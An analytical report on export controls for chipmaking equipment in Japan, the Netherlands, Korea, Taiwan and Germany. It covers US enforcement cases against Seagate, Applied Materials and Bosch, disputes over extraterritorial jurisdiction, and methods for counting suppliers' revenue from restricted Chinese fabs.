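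Since 9 October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), Japanese exporters have also needed a licence when they find a significant risk that unlisted goods will be used to develop conventional weapons. Japanese law is stricter on this point than Dutch law as the Dutch Foreign Ministry interprets it. But the rule concerns weapons development, and it isn't obvious that it would apply to an etching machine just because some of the chips it helps make might later end up in a missile.

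### What the rules mean for the Japanese toolmakers

Tokyo Electron has the most to check, because it makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines, and the 23 items include all three kinds. A model that meets one of the technical descriptions needs a licence for any Chinese customer, though others in the same product line may not need one. Its tracks could also require a licence if they serve EUV lithography. For unlisted models, Tokyo Electron still has to check the End User List and the risk of weapons use.

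Nikon makes immersion lithography machines, which Japan began controlling in July 2023 according to BIS, so it needs METI's approval to send one to China. Canon's lithography machines are mostly for older generations of chips, so they are more likely to fall outside Japan's control list. Whether SCREEN needs approval for its cleaning equipment depends on the model, since the list covers only some types. In 2023, Chen's *Japan semiconductor equipment export control* predicted that Japan would concentrate on lithography and film deposition for advanced processes, which would affect Nikon and Tokyo Electron more than Canon and SCREEN.

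There is little evidence on how METI uses its powers. Tokyo Electron's sales to companies on American lists could have involved equipment that is not on Japan's control list, equipment that METI had licensed, or both.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea licenses exports of "strategic items" under its Foreign Trade Act, using lists based on those of the multilateral control groups. Korean toolmakers have to watch US law more closely than Japanese toolmakers do, because Korea isn't among the exempted countries. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions* reported that when Japan announced its 23 items, the Korean trade ministry's main message was that Korean companies would see little effect. Samsung and SK Hynix run fabs in China that depend on imported equipment, so a stricter Korean policy on equipment for China could hurt Korea's own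 chipmakers unless it exempted their fabs.

Taiwan has gone furthest towards the American method of restricting named buyers. In June 2025 its trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to its own entity list, citing arms proliferation and other national security concerns. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to send either company goods on Taiwan's list of strategic high-tech commodities. Taiwan also added 18 items to its controls on 11 February 2026, and TIMEWELL notes that even open orders needed licences from that day. Taiwan isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its lists voluntarily. Its rules matter less for complete machines than for parts and chips, because the five big toolmakers are all headquartered elsewhere.

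Germany is relevant mainly because Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's sole supplier of lenses and mirrors. Zeiss's deliveries to ASML in Veldhoven stay inside the EU, so they aren't exports under the EU dual-use regulation. Dutch licensing rules apply when the finished machine leaves for China. A German company that exports directly needs a German licence for anything on the EU list, which has included the more accurate immersion machines since November 2025. The Dutch rule on the NXT:1980i doesn't automatically bind German exporters, but the EU regulation lets Germany apply another member state's national list to particular transactions. Both countries apply the EU controls to protect security and prevent unwanted end uses, but each government makes its own decisions.

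### When a sale to a listed fab is lawful

Under Dutch law, ASML may sell to a fab on the US Entity List if the item needs no licence or if the Dutch government has granted one that covers the sale. Normally, a dry lithography machine needs no licence and an NXT:1980i needs one. Under Japanese law, Tokyo Electron may sell such a fab a machine that is outside Japan's equipment list and raises no concern about weapons use, or a listed machine if METI has approved the sale.

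In each case the seller also has to be sure that US law requires no licence, because a Dutch or Japanese licence doesn't replace an American one.

The same rules can also stop a sale that the Entity List would not affect. ASML needs a Dutch licence to send an NXT:1980i to any Chinese fab, including one that makes power chips for washing machines and is not on any list.

| Country | Equipment that needs a licence for every buyer in China | Controls on named buyers | Servicing |
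|---|---|---|---|
| United States, for comparison | More than three dozen types that only advanced production needs | Entity List, with extra rules for Footnote 5 entities | Licence for US parts sent to most listed fabs and advanced production lines; separate limits on US companies and some US staff |
| Netherlands | EU list, plus the NXT:1970i and 1980i and certain deposition, cleaning and inspection machines | No general list; the government reviews the end user and can impose ad hoc licence requirements | Licence for specially designed parts, software and technology for controlled machines; generic parts are free |
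| Japan | The 23 types added in 2023, plus other listed items | End User List, which requires an application unless weapons use is clearly ruled out | Licence for listed software and technology; other items only if the catch-all rules apply |
| Germany | EU list, plus any national additions | No general list; the government can require a licence in particular cases | Licence for parts, software and technology on the control lists |
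| South Korea | Strategic items, based on the multilateral lists | Extra permit if there are concerns about weapons use | Licence for parts and technology that count as strategic items |
| Taiwan | Strategic high-tech commodities | Entity list that includes Huawei and SMIC | Licence for parts and technology that count as strategic commodities |

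## Penalties for foreign firms and the dispute over US jurisdiction

BIS can do a foreign company great harm, mainly because it decides what American suppliers, and many foreign ones, may send that company. It has no power, however, to search a toolmaker's offices in the Netherlands or take money from its Dutch bank account. European governments contested the legal basis for such export controls in 1982, when the US government tried to stop European companies from equipping a Soviet gas pipeline, and they still do.

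### Fines, prosecutions and bans

A civil fine is the usual penalty, and BIS doesn't have to prove that the company meant to break the rules. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum for each violation:

maximum fine = $374,474 or 2 × the value of the transaction, whichever is larger

The dollar amount dates from January 2025. It normally rises with inflation, but the White House budget office (OMB) left it unchanged for 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the price data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Twice the value of the sale exceeds the dollar amount for any sale above about $187,000, so one unlawful sale of a $20 million etcher could cost the seller $40 million.

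In a settlement, BIS sets a base penalty according to how serious the violation was and whether the company reported it. It then adjusts that amount for factors such as the company's cooperation and the quality of its compliance programme.

| | Company reported the violation itself | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the full transaction value |
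| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. BIS's *§ 764.3 Sanctions* sets them at up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department would struggle to extradite a Dutch manager who stayed at home, because extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the sale may have been legal under Dutch law. Travelling abroad would be riskier for the manager. Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport in 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud.

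BIS can also deny a company's export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. If BIS believes a violation is imminent or under way, it can impose a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, and it can renew the order. After a criminal conviction, a denial can last ten years.

Finally, the government can put the foreign company itself on the Entity List. It does not need to find a violation first, so sales that broke no US rule could be enough. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's November rule on AI chips, lists Entity List designations and temporary export bans among the possible consequences for foreigners who help to evade it.

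### Why a foreign court's help is unnecessary

Courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so BIS could not count on a Dutch judge to make ASML pay. BIS doesn't need a Dutch court's help, because a denial order also binds everyone who deals with the company. Under the standard terms, nobody may export or re-export any item subject to the EAR to the denied company, help it acquire such items or use them to service its equipment.

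For ASML, that would mean losing American components for every machine it builds, including those for customers in Taiwan and Korea. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, could no longer ship Veldhoven the light sources it makes for ASML's lithography machines. Losing these parts would be a greater threat to ASML than losing its American sales, which CSIS puts at roughly 16 percent of the company's 2025 revenue, against 27 percent for China.

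The threat of a complete denial order against ASML isn't very credible, because American chipmakers such as Intel have nowhere else to buy EUV machines. But BIS can write a narrower order, and even a short interruption in licences for American parts would be costly.

Suppliers also enforce the rules on each other. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of questions and answers on the Huawei rule, confirms that the rule applies to non-US companies. Under this guidance, a supplier that knows some of its components will end up in products for Huawei, but not which ones, has to ask its customer. If it gets no answer, it needs a licence for all the components. A foreign company may therefore first be affected by US law when a supplier in its own country sends it a questionnaire.

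### Seagate's drives for Huawei

In April 2023 BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million, the agency's largest standalone administrative penalty at the time. The *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* lists 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, involving about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, and Seagate admitted the conduct.

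Seagate's drives were made abroad but fell under US law because of the equipment in its plants. This included a laser system that inspected disks for pits, bumps and particles and was the direct product of American technology. The Huawei rule covers equipment used at any stage of production, but Seagate had considered only the final stage.

Seagate's only two competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei and said so publicly. Seagate's finance chief told a conference in September 2020 that he saw no particular restriction, and the company later extended Huawei more than $1 billion in temporary credit. In January 2021 an equipment supplier warned Seagate that its machines could trigger the rule, but Seagate continued the shipments for another eight months.

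The fine was 27 percent of the value of the sales but, by BIS's (2023) estimate, more than twice Seagate's net profit on them. Seagate could pay in instalments over five years. BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, so the ban would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms.

BIS could easily pursue Seagate because the company had its US headquarters in California. But BIS's reasoning would also apply to a foreign company with no American owner.

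### Applied Materials and the Korean detour

The Applied Materials case concerns ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. Applied built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company had been considering since spring 2020 how to move some of this work to South Korea in case the US government restricted customers such as SMIC. On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC this type of equipment. The next day, a manager at Applied told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

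Applied partly built the modules in Gloucester after SMIC placed an order, then shipped them to its Korean subsidiary with virtually all the parts needed to finish them. Workers in Korea completed and tested most of the modules, and the subsidiary sent them on to SMIC. Applied used this process only for SMIC.

Applied Materials' trade experts thought the Korean work turned the modules into foreign products through "substantial transformation", a customs-law test that doesn't appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the modules had remained American, so the 25 percent threshold for foreign-made machines did not apply. It counted 54 unlawful re-exports and two attempts, worth $126,250,150 in total. The fine was $252,500,300, exactly twice that amount and the legal maximum. Applied also has to complete two audits of its China exports and is subject to a three-year suspended denial order.

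The order describes the commercial pressure on Applied. The company had licence applications pending for the same equipment, but a manager warned in January 2021 that competitors were "knocking on their door" at SMIC. Applied stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, or over $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere.

Much of Applied's trade with SMIC was legal. Applied sold SMIC 180 machines for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, and most of these sales did not need a licence. The enclosures it sent from Singapore for these same implanters were outside US jurisdiction, and BIS did not charge it for them.

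Moving the final assembly of an American machine abroad is therefore not enough to escape US law. It is less clear how much foreign work and how many foreign parts would be enough. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complains in *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test* that BIS offered no clear standard. This uncertainty should worry American companies with foreign plants more than ASML or Tokyo Electron, which design and build most of their machines outside the United States.

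### Has BIS penalised an allied toolmaker?

BIS does not appear to have penalised ASML, Tokyo Electron or any other allied toolmaker for exporting its own equipment. The lack of penalties makes sense if their sales to listed fabs needed no US licence. It doesn't prove that every sale was lawful, since BIS may lack evidence or may prefer to avoid a quarrel with an ally.

In January 2026 BIS fined Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, $1.5 million over transfers of goods within China to SMIC's Beijing company (The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*). In June it fined the German engineering group Bosch $36.2 million. The Bosch case is a better guide for a foreign toolmaker because the goods were foreign-made and the sellers were German subsidiaries.

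BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes $72.4 million in sales of motion sensors and car software to Huawei over four years. The sensors were ordinary consumer parts, but the machines used to make them or their chips were direct products of American technology. In August 2020, a Bosch compliance employee told managers that products with less than 25 percent US content were not a problem. The employee had confused the de minimis rule with the foreign direct product rule, which applies regardless of US content. Several suppliers later warned Bosch, and one cited the Seagate fine. Another compliance employee wrongly attributed that warning to the supplier's "internal policy".

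Bosch reported its own violations, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute because they were not wilful and Bosch had cooperated. Bosch also had to give up $11.4 million in profits, part of which counts towards the fine (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). In total it will pay about $44 million.

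| Company | Value of the sales | Civil fine | Fine as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1,104.7 million | $300.0 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch (2026) | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while the government does less to train exporters. It adds that pending bills could raise fines further.

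Washington has also punished a machine maker in an allied country without relying on US export jurisdiction. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine broke Japanese law by selling the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. In 1988 Congress banned the company's products from the United States for three years.

### Can jurisdiction follow a product?

International law distinguishes the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may enforce its rules only on its own territory, unless another state agrees. BIS mostly respects that limit by fining companies that want to keep trading with the United States and by withholding American goods. The dispute is about whether the United States may make rules for a sale between two foreign companies.

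States generally accept four bases for such rules that could be relevant here. The table shows how each would apply to a Japanese toolmaker that ships an etcher from Japan to a listed Chinese fab.

| Basis | What a state may regulate | Does it support US control of the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct on its own soil | Only of earlier exports of parts or technology from the United States |
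| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies anywhere | Not if the seller is a Japanese company |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with direct and substantial effects on its territory | Weakly, because any harm depends on what others later do with the chips |
| Security | Foreign conduct that threatens the state itself | Arguably, but the usual examples are narrower, such as spying and counterfeiting money |

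None of the four treats a product as having a nationality that its later owners must respect. The best argument for US re-export controls is based on territory. The United States could block a component's export entirely, so it can also allow the export on condition that nobody sends the component to SMIC. A buyer who knows the condition and accepts the component has, in a sense, agreed to it.

This argument works well for an American machine resold from Osaka, and fairly well for a Dutch machine full of controlled American parts. It is much weaker for an etcher that falls under US law because a Taiwanese foundry made the etcher's controller chip on an American machine. The foundry may have accepted conditions when it bought the machine, but the Japanese toolmaker two steps down the chain bought nothing from the United States. Washington therefore has to justify jurisdiction over the etcher's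 sale mainly on security grounds. But if helping a rival make better chips counts as a threat to the state, almost any trade in advanced technology could too.

The EU's approach to re-exports avoids most of this problem. Since March 2024, it has required EU exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a contract term forbidding their foreign customers to re-export the goods to Russia. The legal duty falls on the European seller, and the foreign buyer is bound only by the contract.

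American courts are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly covers re-exports "by United States persons or by foreign persons", and US judges apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with international law.

### The Soviet pipeline and the Sensor judgment

In December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. West European companies were about to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their own countries. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology under licence. The ban also covered contracts these companies had already signed.

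The European Community protested in August that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". Britain directed four companies not to comply, and France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When the first of them left Le Havre on 26 August, the US Commerce Department cut off Dresser France and the French contractor Creusot-Loire from American goods and technology. It later took similar action against British, Italian and West German companies.

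The best-known court ruling came from The Hague on 17 September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v Sensor Nederland*. The French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, sensors used in the search for oil and gas, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor, a Dutch company with a Texan parent, refused to deliver because of the American ban. The president of the district court found that Dutch law governed the contract and then asked whether international law allowed the American rule:

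- Nationality did not justify it, because Sensor was a Dutch company under Dutch law and under a 1956 treaty between the two countries, whoever owned it.
- Security did not justify it, because the ban served foreign policy aims and did not protect the United States from the kind of threat that the principle covers.
- Effects did not justify it, because exporting non-American goods from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

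He ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay a daily penalty.

US officials replied that American parent companies controlled the subsidiaries, and that the European licensees had accepted US export rules in their contracts. The European Community answered that private contracts could not give the US government public authority over European companies. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France denied being party to any such agreement.

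The judgment helps a Dutch toolmaker today on nationality, since ASML has a weaker American connection than Sensor had. It helps less on security, because BIS now justifies its equipment controls by the weapons and surveillance that advanced chips make possible. The case also didn't test the argument about conditions on American parts, because the goods didn't come from the United States. The judgment was a summary ruling by a lower court in a dispute between two companies, so it doesn't bind any court in a future case.

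Both sides could claim partial success in the 1982 dispute. European governments got their companies to deliver, and the United States lifted the ban within five months. But the companies that delivered lost access to American supplies until then, and no European court could restore it.

### The EU blocking statute

The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96, known as the blocking statute, in 1996 after the US Congress passed laws against foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. EU courts may not enforce judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses that the laws cause them. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying a listed law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

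The annex to the EU blocking statute lists US measures on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so the statute does not prohibit ASML from refusing a Chinese order because of US export controls.

The Commission could add the EAR to the annex of the EU blocking statute, but ASML might not welcome this. EU law would then forbid the company to comply with the US controls, and defying them could put its American supplies at risk. The Court of Justice considered a similar conflict in 2021, after a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. It held that the ban on compliance applies even if US authorities have made no specific demand, but that a court must also weigh the economic losses the company would face. The statute therefore gives companies a legal reason to resist US controls but doesn't protect them from the consequences in the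 United States.

### China's countermeasures

China has built a wider set of defences.

| Date | Measure | What it can mean for a foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Unreliable Entity List rules | China can restrict trade and investment by a company that cuts off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons |
| January 2021 | Commerce Ministry rules on foreign extraterritorial laws | The ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign law, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply anyway |
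| June 2021, with further rules in March 2025 | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Nobody may carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies; China can freeze assets and ban transactions |
| April 2026 | Supply chain security regulations | China can use its export controls and anti-sanctions powers together |
| April 2026 | Regulations against unlawful foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction | China can take countermeasures when such jurisdiction harms its interests |

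China's January 2021 rules closely fit disputes over chipmaking equipment because they address foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with a third country, as a US ban on a Dutch sale to SMIC would. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the state-run People's Daily Online, presents the newest regulations as a response to measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development. Those conditions give Beijing wide discretion.

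China's legal objection is weaker because it now claims that its own jurisdiction can follow a product abroad. *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that when China put ten US organisations on its export control list in June 2026, it banned any organisation or individual from transferring Chinese-origin dual-use items to them. In October 2025, China had announced licence requirements for certain foreign-made products with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earth content, but it suspended them the next month.

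### Opposite orders from Washington and Beijing

Suppose a listed fab in Shanghai needs a $50,000 American pump for a Dutch lithography machine. The Dutch toolmaker has one in its Beijing warehouse, but BIS refuses a licence. China's Commerce Ministry then forbids the toolmaker's Chinese subsidiary to comply with the US rule.

If the subsidiary delivers the pump, the maximum civil fine for that one violation is $374,474. The toolmaker would worry far more about a denial order, which could stop production for all its customers. The toolmaker could also face criminal charges because it would be acting deliberately.

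If the subsidiary withholds the pump, the fab can sue it in a Chinese court, which can enforce a judgment against the subsidiary's warehouses, bank accounts and unpaid customer invoices in China. The Chinese government could also restrict the toolmaker's business there. The subsidiary can ask the ministry for an exemption, and the toolmaker can look for a pump that isn't subject to US law, but neither is certain to work in time.

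Most toolmakers would probably comply with US rules, since they could still build machines if they lost the Chinese market. But Chinese retaliation can also disrupt production outside China. The Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, which CSIS attributes partly to US pressure over the Affiliates Rule. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

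The toolmaker would be in a better position if the Dutch government had refused the export, because it could then tell the fab that Dutch law prevented the delivery. Beijing would find it harder to call that refusal extraterritorial, though the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law could still apply if China considered it discriminatory. Allied toolmakers therefore have a reason to prefer their own government's ban to an American one, even when they would lose the same order under either.

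## How to measure revenue from restricted customers

A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker can often supply a listed fab lawfully, so an outsider can't infer its sales to such fabs from the law alone and needs revenue data. The result depends on who counts as a restricted customer and from what date. The House Select Committee on the CCP used two counting methods in its 2025 investigation. For two American toolmakers in 2024, restricted customers accounted for 20 percent of worldwide revenue by one method and 2 percent by the other.

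### The two counts

Both counts start from the same quantity:

R(s, c, t) = revenue that supplier s earned from customer c in period t

The measure should cover the supplier's whole corporate group, because it would otherwise omit sales by an American toolmaker's Malaysian plant. The customer should be the company that uses the machine, even if a dealer placed the order. The period should be as short as the data allow, since a customer's status can change within a year. Revenue normally includes spare parts and servicing as well as machines.

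One count covers customers restricted at the time of sale:

time-of-sale count (s, t) = sum of R(s, c, t) over every customer c that was on a list when the sale took place

The other covers customers that are currently restricted, using one list fixed at date D:

current-list count (s, t) = sum of R(s, c, t) over every customer c that was on a list at date D

If no customer has left the lists, counting revenue from every customer now listed gives a total at least as large as counting only sales to customers who were listed at the time. The difference is revenue from customers that the US government restricted only after they had bought. The Entity List did not require a licence for those earlier sales.

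The time-of-sale count measures how much a supplier earned from companies that the US government had already restricted, so it is the better guide to how suppliers respond to a listing. The current-list count measures how much today's restricted companies have bought over the years. It is more useful for estimating what their fabs can make, since a machine delivered before a listing works just as well afterwards. Neither count measures illegal sales.

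The current-list count tends to rise by construction. BIS often lists fabs that are expanding, so the customers on a list from the end of the period are likely to be ones whose purchases grew. For example, a fab that didn't exist in 2021 and was added to the Entity List in December 2024 can only have raised the count in between. An increase therefore doesn't show that the supplier sought out dangerous customers.

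### An invented example

Suppose one toolmaker sells to three Chinese fabs, with revenue in millions of dollars.

| | When listed | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab A | Before year 1 | 300 | 200 | 50 |
| Fab B | First day of year 3 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Fab C | Just after year 3 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Restricted at the time of sale | | 300 | 200 | 110 |
| Currently restricted (list fixed after fab C's listing) | | 450 | 500 | 610 |

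The time-of-sale count falls by 63 percent over the three years, while the current-list count rises by 36 percent. The same invoices could therefore support both a critic's claim that the toolmaker had expanded its business with restricted companies and the toolmaker's reply that it had cut that business by almost two-thirds.

The choice of list date can also reverse the trend. If the analyst fixes the list in the middle of year 3, it contains only fabs A and B, and the current-list count falls from 400 to 110. A list fixed a few months later also includes fab C, and the count rises.

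### Splitting a change in the time-of-sale count

The time-of-sale count can change because suppliers sell more or less to listed customers, or because the list itself grows. To separate the two, split the change as follows:

change in count = change in sales to customers listed throughout + this year's sales to newly listed customers

If a customer has left the lists, subtract last year's sales to it.

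In the example, the count fell by 90 between years 2 and 3 because sales to fab A, which was listed throughout, fell by 150, while newly listed fab B added 60.

Fab B's contribution is positive, at 60, even though the toolmaker sold it less than the year before, because its listing moved 100 of existing annual business into the count. The toolmaker then cut that business by 40. In total, the growth of the list added 100 to restricted revenue, while sales to the two listed fabs fell by 190.

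This split is essential when a toolmaker's time-of-sale count has risen. If BIS lists several existing customers, the count can triple without any additional machines going to those fabs. The committee didn't publish this split, so its totals can't show how much of any increase came from new listings.

### Building a dated list of customers

The analyst needs the dates when each customer joined or left each list. The US government's Consolidated Screening List provides these dates for the Entity List, but matching its names to customers takes work. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) started with 1,227 Chinese firms from the Entity List. They had only English versions of the firms' names from the screening list, so they had to look up the Chinese names and company registration numbers before they could search a database of company accounts.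 They found some financial data for 660 firms, but only 149 had enough for the analysis.

Aliases can cause double counting. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, draws on 1,120 entries for Chinese organisations from three BIS lists. Removing aliases left 732 organisations.

The total also depends on which lists are used. The committee also counts companies that the Pentagon has listed but BIS hasn't, so its February 2025 list adds all of CXMT's earlier purchases to the current-list count. A study of export licences should record each list separately and report CXMT on its own line.

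Including affiliates can change the result even more. The committee counted the ones it knew of. When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, Applied Materials expected it to reduce fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million, according to DQ India's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom*. BIS has since suspended the rule, but the forecast shows how much business one company had with affiliates that the older standard did not cover. By comparison, the committee's 2024 time-of-sale figure for all three American toolmakers was $786 million.

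### The problem with Applied Materials

Applied gave the committee revenue figures only for companies listed as of November 2024, without their affiliates. Most of the other data used a list from February 2025 and included affiliates. Between the two dates, BIS listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, all three of which were among Applied's top Chinese customers. The committee therefore left Applied out of its totals based on the current list. Those totals cover four toolmakers, or two for American companies alone.

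The committee apparently kept Applied in its time-of-sale totals for the three American companies, although Applied's data don't fit that count either. Applied's fiscal 2022 ended in October 2022, and YMTC wasn't added to the Entity List until December. Any sales to YMTC in fiscal 2022 would count as restricted even though YMTC wasn't restricted yet, which would inflate the starting level and exaggerate any later decline. Omitting the affiliates lowers the totals in every year, with an unknown effect on the trend.

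The committee also labels its figures inconsistently. In its main text, it reports that the American companies' sales to customers restricted at the time of sale fell by 56 percent from 2022 to 2024. In a note, it reports that these sales rose by 16 percent and that sales to customers on the current list fell. Anyone quoting a figure should check the definition next to it and any other place the committee uses it.

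### Listings in the middle of a year

Suppose a fab buys $120 million of equipment in a year and BIS lists the fab on 1 October. The time-of-sale count for that year is $120 million if the analyst treats the fab as listed for the whole year, and zero if the analyst treats it as listed only from the following year. Dividing the revenue evenly by month gives $30 million for October to December, but this could be far off if the fab rushed to buy before the listing.

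Using transaction dates solves most of the problem. The committee counted sales to SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn as restricted only from December 2024. The analyst still has to choose between the order date, the shipment date and the date the sale is entered in the accounts, which can be months apart for a large machine. The shipment date fits export controls best because the licence requirement applies to the shipment. BIS listings also have an announcement date and an effective date, which Crosignani and colleagues found is usually five days later.

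### Fiscal years and part-year data

Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 ended in March 2024, KLA's and Lam's in June, Applied's in October and ASML's in December. A "2024" total that adds up these fiscal years therefore covers 21 months, from April 2023 to December 2024. To keep each company's figures comparable from year to year, the committee used fiscal years for every toolmaker except one, for which it had calendar-year data.

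Fiscal-year figures are reasonable for following one company, but they make it difficult to compare companies around an Entity List addition. YMTC was added in December 2022, which falls in fiscal 2022 for ASML and fiscal 2023 for the other four companies. Quarterly data would let an analyst compare all five around the same event.

The committee also scaled up part-year figures for 2025 to a full year:

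annualised revenue = part-year revenue × 12 ÷ number of months

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four can misstate the annual total when sales are uneven, as they often are for expensive machines. If a fab buys four $60 million machines a year and receives two of them in the first quarter, the calculation gives $480 million when the real total is $240 million. Comparing the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier avoids the multiplication, though one delayed delivery can still distort the comparison.

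### Shares, units and money

An analyst can divide revenue from restricted customers by the supplier's Chinese revenue or by its worldwide revenue. The two shares are related:

restricted share of worldwide revenue = restricted share of Chinese revenue × China's share of worldwide revenue

Restricted customers accounted for 21.3 percent of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue in 2024, down from 24.6 percent in 2023, according to the time-of-sale count by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee puts China at 44 percent of the company's 2024 revenue, so restricted customers accounted for about 9 percent of worldwide revenue, a larger share than in 2023. The worldwide share measures how much the supplier depends on restricted customers. To see whether the supplier changed its mix of Chinese customers, the share of Chinese revenue is the better measure.

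The committee found that restricted customers' share of Lam's Chinese revenue fell from 29 percent in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024. That is a drop of 22 percentage points, or 76 percent in relative terms, though the committee describes it as "22% less".

The committee added up the companies' revenues before calculating the percentage that came from restricted customers. This gives large companies more weight than averaging each company's percentage would. If one supplier earns $10 million of its $100 million in revenue from restricted customers and another earns $10 million of its $20 million, the combined share is 17 percent, while the average of their separate shares is 30 percent.

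A country's share of a supplier's sales can also depend on whether the analyst counts machines or revenue. China took 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but provided only 36 percent of its revenue, because ASML sells its most expensive machines, the EUV models, elsewhere. Unit counts are better for estimating how much production capacity a fab is adding, provided the analyst separates immersion machines from dry ones. Revenue is a better measure of the supplier's dependence, and it is the only one that can include servicing.

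### What the fixed exchange rates do

ASML reports in euros and Tokyo Electron in yen. The committee converted every year's figures at $1.14 per euro and $0.0071 per yen. These rates are close to the market rates of spring 2025 and higher than the average rates during the companies' fiscal 2024.

| Time-of-sale count, fiscal 2024 | ASML | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's figure | $2.98 billion | $1.23 billion |
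| Committee's rate | $1.14 per euro | $0.0071 per yen |
| Approximate average market rate | $1.082 per euro | $0.0069 per yen |
| Figure at the market rate | $2.83 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Effect of the fixed rate | +5% | +3% |

Multiplying a figure by the market rate and dividing by the committee's rate converts it. This lowers the combined total of the two figures from $4.21 billion to about $4.03 billion. The committee's estimate of $38 billion for all Chinese revenue in 2024 falls by a smaller percentage, about 2 percent or $0.75 billion, because the American companies already report in dollars.

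The market exchange rate has to cover the same months as the revenue. For Tokyo Electron, that period is the year to March 2024, because the committee's percentages imply worldwide revenue of about ¥1.85 trillion, close to the ¥1.83 trillion the company reported for that year. Using the yen's average for calendar 2024, about $0.0066, would wrongly suggest an error of 8 percent.

The committee's fixed exchange rates keep currency movements from distorting sales trends. The yen averaged about $0.0089 in Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2022, and at market rates, sales that stayed the same in yen from then to fiscal 2024 would have fallen by 22 percent in dollars. Fixed rates also leave each company's percentages unchanged, because the same rate applies to the numerator and the denominator. The best practice is to calculate growth in the company's own currency and to convert sales to dollars at the average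 exchange rate for each period.

### Where the data come from

Few public sources name both the supplier and the customer.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers' filings | Total revenue and revenue from China, usually each quarter | Most customers' names |
| Chinese customs records | Imports by country of origin and type of equipment | The buyer, the maker's nationality, servicing |
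| SEMI billings | The size of the world and regional markets | Individual suppliers and customers |
| Chinese fabs' accounts | A fab's total investment and sometimes its main suppliers | Purchases from each toolmaker; many private fabs |
| Data requested by Congress | Revenue by supplier and customer | Public access to the underlying records |

Toolmakers' filings are a natural place to start. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* combined financial and market-share data to compare American, Japanese, Dutch and Chinese companies. A toolmaker's revenue from China is an upper limit on its direct sales to restricted fabs there, because it also includes sales to unrestricted Chinese fabs and to foreign-owned ones, such as Samsung's.

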